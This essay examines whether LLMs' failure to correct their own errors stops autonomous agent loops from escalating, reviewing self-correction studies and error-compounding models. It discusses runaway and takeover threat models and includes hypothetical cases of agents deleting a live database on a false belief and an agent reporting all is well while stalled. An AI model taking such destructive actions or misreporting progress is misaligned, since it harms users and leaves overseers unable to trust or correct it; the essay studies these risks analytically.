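# Failed self-correction as a brake on autonomous agent loops

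## What is the argument that failed self-correction stops runaway agent loops?

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt. Software that gives the model tools and a memory also lets it act. The model reads files, web pages or messages, chooses an action such as running a program or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats the process until some condition ends the run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an *agent* in roughly these terms and calls the software around the model its *harness*. An *agent loop* is one or more models running repeatedly, with each output or action becoming input to the next step and no human prompt in between.

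Suppose a company gives two agents the job of cutting its server rental bill. The first agent writes a plan, carries out the opening steps and passes the plan on with a note of what it did. The second revises the plan, carries out a few more steps and passes it back. No human reads the exchange. In the third round, one agent mistakenly writes that a database is no longer in use, and from then on both agents read that sentence before they act.

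Some people expect agent loops like these to run away. That fear spread in early 2026 with Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans may only read. Fortune (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying it marked "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines keep improving themselves and escape human control. One reply is that the models are poor at correcting their own mistakes without outside information about what is wrong, so agents left alone with each other's plans should spoil them before the plans become dangerous.

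### The terms

*Intrinsic self-correction* is a model revising its own output using only its own judgement, without test results, tool output, human comments or the correct answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to distinguish this from some earlier experiments, in which researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. That rule lets a model fix wrong answers but keeps it from spoiling right ones, so the gains are weak evidence of what it could do alone.

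*External feedback* is information that a loop receives about its output from a source other than its own models, such as a test result, a server's reply or a person's answer. A *closed loop* is an agent loop that receives none. Other papers use these terms differently. Huang and colleagues count comments from a different model as external, but under this definition the second of the two server agents is inside the loop, so its criticism is not external feedback, however useful. Chen and colleagues call a system closed when no human reviews its changes, even if it runs its work through a test suite. The argument needs the narrower sense because it depends entirely on the absence of outside information, and removing human review removes only one source of that information.

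A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate output, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a model trained to judge. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier approves a wrong output. A *stopping rule* is the condition that ends the loop. It can be the agents' own judgement that the job is finished, or a limit on steps, time or money that someone set beforehand. Programmers sometimes forget to include one. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* shows this problem in three lines of code that run an agent forever. The last line is a comment containing the question of when the work counts as done.

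*Escalation* can mean growth in competence, activity or severity over a loop's run. Competence is what the loop can achieve, and it would grow if the server agents found savings by round fifty that were beyond them in round one. Activity is how much the loop does, in commands sent, money spent or further agents started. Severity is how harmful the loop's actions are, and it grows when the agents go from deleting old logs to deleting records that customers depend on. One of these can grow while another shrinks, and much of the disagreement about the argument comes from switching between them. A *brake* is a process that reliably stops or reverses escalation without anyone intervening.

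### The argument in its strongest form

1. A closed loop gets no outside information about its errors.
2. Each pass therefore adds errors at least as fast as it removes them.
3. So the quality of the loop's plans and instructions falls or levels off.
4. Escalation needs quality to hold or rise.
5. So the loop burns out before it escalates.

No single author appears to have made all five steps. This version of the argument is a reconstruction from research on self-correction and essays by sceptics of runaway AI. Several of these sceptics supply a part of the argument, and some would reject its conclusion.

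The argument that missing information leads to accumulating errors starts with Huang and colleagues, who ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer to begin with. Their intuitive explanation is that a well-trained model's first answer is already close to the best it can do with the question. A request to review that answer adds words to the prompt but no knowledge, and those words may lead the model to a different and worse reply. In the server example, the agent that misread the evidence about the database rereads the same evidence with the same judgement, so it has no particular reason to reach a different conclusion.

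The *repair rate* is the probability that one revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the *regression rate* is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, 90 of them right. With a repair rate of 30 percent and a regression rate of 5 percent, one revision fixes three of the ten wrong steps on average but breaks four or five of the right ones. The plan gets worse, even though the agent is six times as likely to fix a given wrong step as to break a given right one. So the premise about errors doesn't depend on models being very bad at correction. The more steps are already right, the smaller the regression rate needed for revision to add more errors than it removes.

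The best-known argument that such errors accumulate comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of language models as a route to human-level AI. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1 percent, that probability falls to one half after about 70 tokens. In seminar materials quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he adds, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." LeCun's argument is about a single stretch of text, not agents revising plans, but the same formula fits the loop if *n* counts rounds of revision instead of tokens. If every pass over the server plan had a 5 percent chance of introducing a mistake that no later pass removes, the plan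 would more likely than not contain one by the fourteenth pass.

Quality may also level off instead of falling, reaching a *ceiling* that more rounds of revision do not raise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improvement, cites work in which self-refinement stalls within a few rounds, and other work in which faulty reflection strengthens a wrong belief instead of removing it.

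The closest scholarly statement of the first three steps concerns training a model on its predecessor's outputs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) starts from the standard measure of training error. When a successor *R* learns from text generated by its predecessor *Q*, the expected error is the entropy of *Q*, which *R* cannot change, plus a term for the distance between the two. That term is never negative and is zero only when *R* equals *Q*, so the best *R* can do is copy *Q*. With finite samples the copy will usually be poor. In the simplest model, where each generation draws *N* samples and uses their frequencies as the next distribution, an average of 1/*N* of the remaining diversity is lost each time. The paper's thesis is that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement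 operator". This applies to agent loops only by analogy, since the server agents rewrite a text and don't change their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But in both cases, a change can be called an improvement only by some independent criterion.

Sceptics tend to assume more than defend the premise that escalation needs quality. The Decoder reports that LeCun thinks scenarios in which AI systems form their own goals and deceive people are exaggerated, because he believes that danger begins only with autonomous systems and that language models cannot truly plan. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that speed up AI research, offers a more careful version of the argument for growth in competence. It allows that only part of a gain may carry over from one system to the next, and that a very autonomous workflow can feed little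 back when its outputs fail evaluation. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues in its subtitle that self-improvement is real "but it doesn't lead to fast takeoff".

The closest description of loops burning out comes from Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written when the site was four days old, described agents starting religions, strikes and marketplaces and then dropping them, and called the place "a graveyard of abandoned projects". It attributed this to the models being able to manage only tasks a few hours long, not to failed self-correction. Notes from Zero's *When Agent Loops Stop Moving*, an essay by someone who let an agent run a whole hackathon project, concludes from one such stall that "autonomous agent loops do not automatically compound." That agent kept waking up and reporting that all was well, so even this sympathetic account describes a loop that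 kept running after it stopped making progress.

### Where it can fail

Many loops that people run, including the one in the example, get outside information, contrary to the argument's premise. A server that receives a bad command returns an error message, and a bill arrives at the end of the month. Zenil and colleagues, whose mathematics the argument relies on, themselves stress the difference between loops that get outside information and loops that don't. A system can run with hardly any human labour and still read instruments, query databases and submit its work to a proof checker. A chess program that learns by playing itself generates all its own games, but the rules of chess determine who won. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the literature: "pure closed loops degrade", but no practical system has to run one. They add that nobody has established how little outside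 information is enough.

In one simple model, a loop may need very little outside information to correct its errors. Zenil and colleagues let each generation mix in a fraction α of outside truth, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error still goes to zero even though the outside share does too, because the values of α add up without limit. If α falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the values have a finite sum, and half of the original error remains permanently. The model makes the favorable assumptions that the outside information is true and that the loop absorbs it, but an agent can also read an error message and draw the wrong lesson.

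The second premise does not follow from the first, because a loop with no outside information need not get worse. Zenil and colleagues explain why. Processing cannot extract more information about the world than the available evidence contains, but a reasoner with limited time has rarely extracted all of it. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, but finding them still takes work. Similarly, if the server plan lists the same machine twice, or its savings do not add up, a second reading can catch the error without outside information. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis according to which unaided self-correction keeps some value for explicit, checkable constraints like these, and less for open-ended reasoning.

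LeCun's formula is open to the same objection. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics but lists three assumptions behind it: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery after a wrong step. Dropping any of these makes the predicted decline in accuracy less steep, often much less. The dispute over self-correction is about the third assumption, so the formula cannot settle it. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that a model thinking aloud can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. This refutes the claim that error can only grow, but it does not show that revision helps on average, which depends on how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right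 ones.

The fourth step also does not fully follow from the third. As the fourth premise is worded, steady quality is enough for escalation, and quality that levels off is steady. The inference works only for competence, which by definition cannot grow without improvement. Two agents stuck at the standard of their tenth plan can keep sending commands of that standard until the money runs out.

Escalation in activity or severity does not seem to require good work from the agent. Failure can itself produce activity. freeCodeCamp explains that an agent rereads all its failed attempts before trying again, so every retry costs more than the one before. *The Coming Loop*, an essay on programming with agents, describes a similar habit in which models respond to each local fault by adding another local defence. A loop amplifies this, so the code grows while its design gets worse. Severity requires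 even less skill. Deleting the live database takes one command and one false sentence in the plan, and the harm depends on the permissions that the company gave the agents. Other writers therefore see the same compounding of errors as grounds for alarm. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) calls recursion "an error amplifier" and sees the danger there, and *The Agentic Surge* (2026) uses LeCun's point to warn against giving such models the power to act.

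Burning out also requires that something end the loop. If the agents themselves judge when to stop, they have to notice the decline using the same ability that is supposed to be failing. A spending limit will end the loop, but it would do so even if the agents' plans were excellent, so failed self-correction isn't what stops it.

### What "reliably" demands

It is plainly reasonable to claim that some agent loops stop on their own. Calling failed self-correction a brake is a much stronger claim, because it implies that it can be relied on to stop them.

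Failed self-correction has to stop the loop without supervision. If a manager notices that the server plan has turned to nonsense and switches the agents off, the manager has stopped the loop. The brake also has to work across tasks, but the argument itself implies that its strength would vary. Chen and colleagues observe that training on self-generated material works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. If agent loops follow the same pattern, the brake would be strongest on philosophy and religion and weakest on tasks where a computer immediately reports whether a command succeeded, such as breaking into other computers.

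The argument also has to hold for stronger models. Failed self-correction can stop runaway loops only until developers fix it, and they have a strong commercial incentive to do so. The 2023 essay *On AutoGPT* described one of the first programs to turn a language model into an agent as easily distracted and prone to getting stuck. It concluded that "For now, AutoGPT is harmless," but said the tendency to get stuck would be easy to fix. Astral Codex Ten similarly warns that the graveyard on Moltbook is "probably temporary" if the length of task that models can manage keeps doubling about every five months.

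The brake also has to act before the loop does serious harm. A decline in average quality over a hundred rounds doesn't prevent harm in round four, when the plan is still coherent enough to carry out and already contains the sentence about the database. The acceptable failure rate depends on the worst thing the loop is likely to do before it stops. A brake that fails one time in twenty may be good enough for two agents with access to a folder of old logs, but it would not be if they had the password to the customer records.

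## How well do models correct their own work without outside help?

The argument's second premise is that each pass of a closed loop adds at least as many errors as it removes. Right and wrong steps are hard to count in something like the server plan, so researchers usually test the premise on questions with known answers. A model answers, reviews its answer and answers again, all without seeing the answer key. The researchers then compare the two scores.

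### The early results

By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from having models review their own answers. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment on datasets that had shown such gains. They asked each model to answer a question, criticise its answer, and answer again in light of the criticism, then repeated the last two steps once. When they used the answer key to decide when to stop, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without the key, it scored 74.7 percent on GSM8K and 41.8 percent on CommonSenseQA after two rounds of review. The stronger GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on GSM8K, and Meta's Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent.

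No model finished above its first score on any of the tests, but the losses varied widely. GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the maths and 34 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. They tested GPT-4 on only 200 maths problems, and it got 13 fewer right than at first. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, went from 91.5 percent to 90 or 91 depending on the wording of the request, a drop that could easily be noise.

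Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a first request that left out some of the requirements. With an earlier study's prompts, self-review raised the score on a constrained writing task from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they put the full requirements into the first request, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent and self-review lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) splits self-correction into finding a mistake and fixing it. The study used 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. On four of the five tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.87 percent of cases.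 Making the models reason at length about every step led them to report more mistakes in solutions that had none. But when Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of the mistake, wrong solutions improved and right ones suffered little. Most of the models were checking PaLM 2's work rather than their own, so the study tests error-finding in general more than self-review.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were similarly negative, finding no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks when prompting was the only source of feedback. They objected to experiments that used the answer key or started from a worse first answer than the model could have given. They allowed exceptions for unusually favourable tasks, such as questions whose answers break into parts the model can check one at a time.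 They also found that reliable external feedback and large-scale training could make self-correction work.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, still lists the unreliability of unaided self-correction among the field's most consequential findings. Newer measurements are more mixed.

### Newer tests

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). One round of review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Most models got worse on BoolQ (20 of 28), but fewer than half did on GSM8K (10 of 28) and Corr2Cause (9 of 26).

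In two of Zhang's results, as in the 100-step plan, the effect of self-correction depended heavily on the share of answers that were right to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each repaired 35 percent of their wrong answers. The small model spoiled 19.1 percent of its right answers, and the large one only 5.4 percent. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the large model's fell by 1.1, because the small model had got only 17.4 percent right at first and so had many answers to repair and few to spoil.

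That first score is suspiciously low, since GPT-3.5 scored 75.9 percent on the same problems in 2023. Some of the 25.5 points may therefore reflect a poor first attempt, a problem Kamoi and colleagues warned about. Zhang could check only two of the 82 results against individual answers.

The best evidence against the premise is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026). They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (version 3 or 2.5, depending on the test) on six benchmarks. These were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames; BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge; and Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, and the task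 is to find values that make every clause true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires reading through the clauses.

Review significantly raised scores on all six benchmarks when results were pooled across the five models. The gains were largest on SAT, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Mistral Large from 34.6 to 65.0 percent. Stav and colleagues report that review removed an average of 65.66 percent of the original SAT errors, but their published accuracies imply 68.5 percent when averaged across the five models and 57 percent when the models' errors are pooled. Review turned right answers wrong in at most 2.1 percent of SAT cases for any model, but in up to 13.25 percent of cases on the two question-answering benchmarks.

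Those last percentages are shares of all cases, including the ones the model got wrong at first, so they understate how often review changes a right answer to a wrong one. The table converts some of the published results into repair and regression rates.

| Model and test | Source | Right at first | Repair rate | Regression rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
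| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | Stav and colleagues | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

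The last row counts as a gain, but it is hardly self-correction in the ordinary sense. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three quarters of its right answers, but it had so few that it still finished slightly ahead. A model that was mostly guessing again could produce a similar result. On SAT, the same model corrected most of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones, which suggests it could tell them apart.

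Stav and colleagues tested whether this difference depends on how easy a task is to check. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard for ease of checking and for the amount of reasoning required. The average gain from review correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The exact correlations deserve little weight because there were only 23 tasks and models did the rating, but their direction fits the SAT result.

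Stav and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which they thought review might help, so the pooled gains don't represent tasks in general. Their SAT review prompt included an instruction to check every clause one by one, which the first prompt lacked. They also didn't compare review with using the same computing time for several fresh attempts. The gains may therefore come partly from better instructions or extra computation. This hardly matters for the second premise, because the models improved their answers without any information about whether those answers were right.

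### Why review fails

One explanation is that a model has the same blind spots when it reviews its work as when it produced it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models their own wrong answers to maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong. GPT-3.5 identified 82 percent but repaired only 27 percent, so detecting an error is not enough to fix it. When Li had GPT-3.5 guess where its mistake was and work from that guess, it repaired 26 of 168 errors instead of 45. Being given the true locations had helped in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, which suggests that the value of a hint depends on its accuracy.

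If blind spots are the problem, stronger models might repair a smaller share of their errors, because their first answers don't contain the easy ones. Li found this pattern and called it the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek-Chat got 94 percent of the problems right at first but repaired only 17 percent of its errors in one revision. GPT-3.5 started at 66 percent and repaired 27 percent of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku started at 70 percent and repaired 29 percent. Li's explanation is that weaker models make more calculation errors, while stronger ones misread the problem or choose the wrong approach.

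This is thin evidence for a general rule. Li tested only three models, all fairly old, and their margins of error overlap. DeepSeek-Chat's rate is based on only 30 errors, five of which it corrected. Li also resubmitted only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues found mixed results. Their strongest model, Gemini Pro, corrected about 9 percent of its errors on the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the smallest share of any model they tested, but it corrected all seven of its SAT errors.

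Another explanation is that the old answer stays in the prompt and influences the new one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, dropped from 51.9 to 17.5 percent on a set of competition maths problems when given one wrong solution.

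Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, to examine what the models took from the drafts. They represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and measured how many changes would turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to its structure than those they wrote from scratch. Accuracy fell on most tests even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly rejected the draft itself, although some other models partly recovered.

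This is a worse problem than failing to notice mistakes. In the server example, the second agent might correctly conclude that the first agent's plan is flawed and still write a new plan with the same structure.

The drafts in that experiment came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers. Its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took many independent answers from the same model and chose the most common one, accuracy rose steadily. Since voting also uses no outside information, the decline came from how the loop used its earlier work. A closed loop can avoid it by generating each answer from scratch and then voting.

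Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, found that the performance of an image-editing agent built on Google's Gemini levelled off with retries rather than declining. The share of tasks completed rose from 62 percent at the first attempt to 70 at the second, 75 at the third and about 79 at the fifth. But the agent had outside help. Software tools carried out each plan, and a second copy of Gemini compared the resulting image with the original and told the planner what had gone wrong. The agent also stopped as soon as the second copy approved, so later attempts could not undo a success and the completion rate could only rise or stay flat. Any results approved by mistake also counted as successes. The study is therefore evidence that retries bring diminishing returns, but it provides little evidence on whether unaided revision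 does harm.

A third explanation is that a request to revise encourages a model to change its answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on their answers to classification questions. The models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not blind. GPT-4 changed 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6 points, because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones and a changed wrong answer can become a different wrong answer.

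Zhang found the same sensitivity to wording in 11 newer models on BoolQ. All five review instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch led models to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the Codenames experiment by Stav and colleagues, where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7 percent of turns and its score fell.

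More cautious instructions can prevent this damage, but they can also stop a model from fixing its mistakes. Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer to each maths problem unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model kept every answer, so its score stayed at 533 out of 1,319.

### Models that check themselves while thinking

Most of the early experiments used models that answered after little or no deliberation. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, often check and revise that reasoning unprompted, so their first answer may already be the result of several rounds of self-review.

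This internal checking seems to help, but not much. *First Try Matters* (2025), an analysis of eight reasoning models, reports that the text after a model's first possible answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent. Most of the later checks confirmed the answer the model already had. The models also checked themselves more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would presumably be more useful.

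There is also a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) analyses a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning in which the reasoner also checks its own steps. In this model, checking raises accuracy even if the checker is not strong, as long as its rates of rejecting right steps and accepting wrong ones stay within certain bounds.

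The evidence is less clear for reasoning models that are explicitly asked to review a finished answer. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K and changed only 4.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong on the same problems, although a length limit had cut off much of its reasoning. Gemini Pro improved on every benchmark that Stav and colleagues used, usually by a point or two.

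Contextual drag also looks weaker in stronger models. With one wrong draft in the prompt, GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores on four sets of competition maths problems ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6. GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points on the same sets. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on maths, where both models already scored between 77 and 99 percent, so the two models may be more vulnerable on other tasks.

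The large losses of 2023 therefore look like a poor guide to current models. Huang and colleagues' explanation for them, that reviewing a good first answer adds little, has held up better than the numbers. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the claim that review is now mostly harmless for them is an extrapolation.

### Where the second premise holds

The second premise does not hold in general. It held for most open-weight models on BoolQ but was false for all five models that Stav and colleagues tested on SAT. It is most plausible when a model is usually right already and has no definite way to check its work.

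A model reviewing the server plan could correct its sums and still leave in the false sentence about the database. The plan would then be more consistent, and so easier to carry out, but it would still contain its most dangerous error. The premise also covers every pass of the loop, while most of these experiments stopped after one or two.

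## What happens to errors when revision is repeated many times?

An agent loop can run for hundreds of rounds. Several research groups extrapolate that far from the results of one or two revisions, using the same calculation, which needs only the repair rate and the regression rate.

### The two-rate model

Suppose a language model answers a large set of questions and then revises all its answers over and over. Let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the repair rate and *b* the regression rate. A revision repairs a share *a* of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − *q*)*a* to the score. It also spoils a share *b* of the right answers, which takes away *qb*. The change per round is therefore

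(1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*

Revision raises the score when few answers are right and tends to lower it when nearly all are. Suppose *q* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer, and *b* is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. Corrections and new errors cancel when (1 − *q*)*a* = *qb*, or *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* stay constant, this is the ceiling, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *a* − *b*.

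In an invented case with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Over three rounds of revision, a model that starts with half its answers right goes from 0.50 to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.70. A model that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84, then 0.80, then 0.78. Both approach 0.75, so the ceiling is a lower limit for the second model. The 100-step plan from earlier, with a repair rate of 30 percent and a regression rate of 5 percent, would settle at about 86 right steps. It started with 90, so it would lose about four on average, and more revision would not recover them.

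The argument's second premise, that each pass adds errors at least as fast as it removes them, is therefore true only of a loop that starts at or above its ceiling. A loop that starts with high accuracy is hard to improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the repair rate must be three times the regression rate to break even when 75 percent of answers are right, and nineteen times when 95 percent are right. At 95 percent, a regression rate above about 5.3 percent guarantees a loss even if the model repairs every error.

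LeCun's formula for compounding errors is the special case in which the repair rate *a* is zero and the score shrinks towards zero. With any constant repair rate above zero, the score levels off above zero, although that limit can be very low. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which studies how one true statement can mislead teams of agents, reports a case where right-to-wrong changes outnumbered wrong-to-right ones five to one, starting from a score of about one half. At that ratio, the limit is one sixth. The paper treats the long-run limit as an extrapolation that holds only if the rates stay the same.

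Individual answers keep changing even after overall accuracy levels off. In the invented case, at an accuracy of 0.75, each round still corrects 7.5 answers in a hundred and spoils another 7.5. The formula predicts how accurate the loop will be if it keeps running, but includes nothing that would make it stop.

### Ceilings from measured rates

The experiments by Stav and colleagues give real values for *a* and *b*. For Mistral Large on the SAT logic problems, *a* ≈ 0.50 and *b* ≈ 0.06, which puts the ceiling near 0.89. The model scored 65 percent after its one revision, so the formula implies that it still had a good deal to gain from further revision. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, *a* ≈ 0.20 and *b* ≈ 0.38, which puts the ceiling near 0.34. It started at about that level, with 35 percent, and its score barely moved, although 26 percent of its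 answers switched between right and wrong.

| Model and test | Source | Right at first | After one revision | Ceiling if the rates hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 34.6% | 65.0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 34.5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | Stav and colleagues | 39.0% | 42.8% | 58% |
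| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | Zhang | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92% |

The last column extrapolates from a single measured revision in every row. Nobody in these two studies ran the later rounds.

The calculation is also unreliable when the regression rate is close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, so the formula gives a ceiling of 100 percent. But the published percentages correspond to about 177 right answers, and with a true regression rate of 1.7 percent, a sample of that size would show no regressions about one time in twenty. That rate would lower the ceiling to about 98 percent, and even that small difference matters a lot for a plan with a hundred steps.

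### How well the formula fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the two rates in one round of revision, used them to predict the whole curve, and then ran five rounds to compare, using eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets. They judged the fit by plotting the curves together and report a close match. With Llama3-8B, they also set the initial share of right answers at values from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy reached the same level each time, which is the formula's most distinctive prediction.

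However, the set-up favoured the formula. In each round, the researchers showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again, so old mistakes could not pile up in the prompt. They may pile up for an agent that rereads a growing file of notes. The models tested are also old by now.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many more rounds in *MarkovScale*, having three reasoning models rethink their previous answers to maths problems up to 64 times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 89.6 percent without rethinking, 91.2 percent after 8 rounds and 92.0 percent after 64. Its GSM8K scores were 87.0, 88.4 and 88.2 percent. The larger QwQ-32B started and finished at 94.8 percent on GSM8K. Scores varied more on the smaller test sets, but they generally levelled off, and most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

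Wang and colleagues also compared the ceiling from the formula with the accuracy that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached. The average error was 2.88 percent, and the error was 0.1 percent or less on three of the five datasets. This close match is weaker evidence for a ceiling if they took the rates from the same runs, as their definition of the bound suggests. Over a long run, an answer must go from right to wrong about as often as it goes from wrong to right, which makes *a*/(*a* + *b*) close to the average accuracy whether or not the rates stayed constant. The flat scores over 64 rounds are better evidence for a ceiling than the match.

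Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that extra passes, up to five, added almost no new information after the first revision. In the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 lost 13 answers, eight in the first round of review and five in the second. Losses should slow like this when a model starts above its ceiling, though two drops are too few to test a curve.

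The formula's main weakness is that it treats all questions alike. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Each round, it has a 60 percent chance of correcting each of 50 of them and no chance of correcting the other 50. In the first round it repairs 30, a repair rate of 30 percent. In the second it repairs 12 of the remaining 70, or 17 percent. If the model never spoils a right answer, the formula predicts that all 100 errors will eventually disappear, but 50 will remain. An estimate of the ceiling based on one round of revision can therefore be too high.

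Differences between tasks seem to matter in practice. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repairing their own programs, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich tested whether rates measured separately for each step could predict the final accuracy of a sequence in which one small model reworked an answer and another then checked it. With one set of rates for all tasks, the prediction was off by 12 points on a group of algebra problems. With separate rates for each kind of task, the error fell to 2 points.

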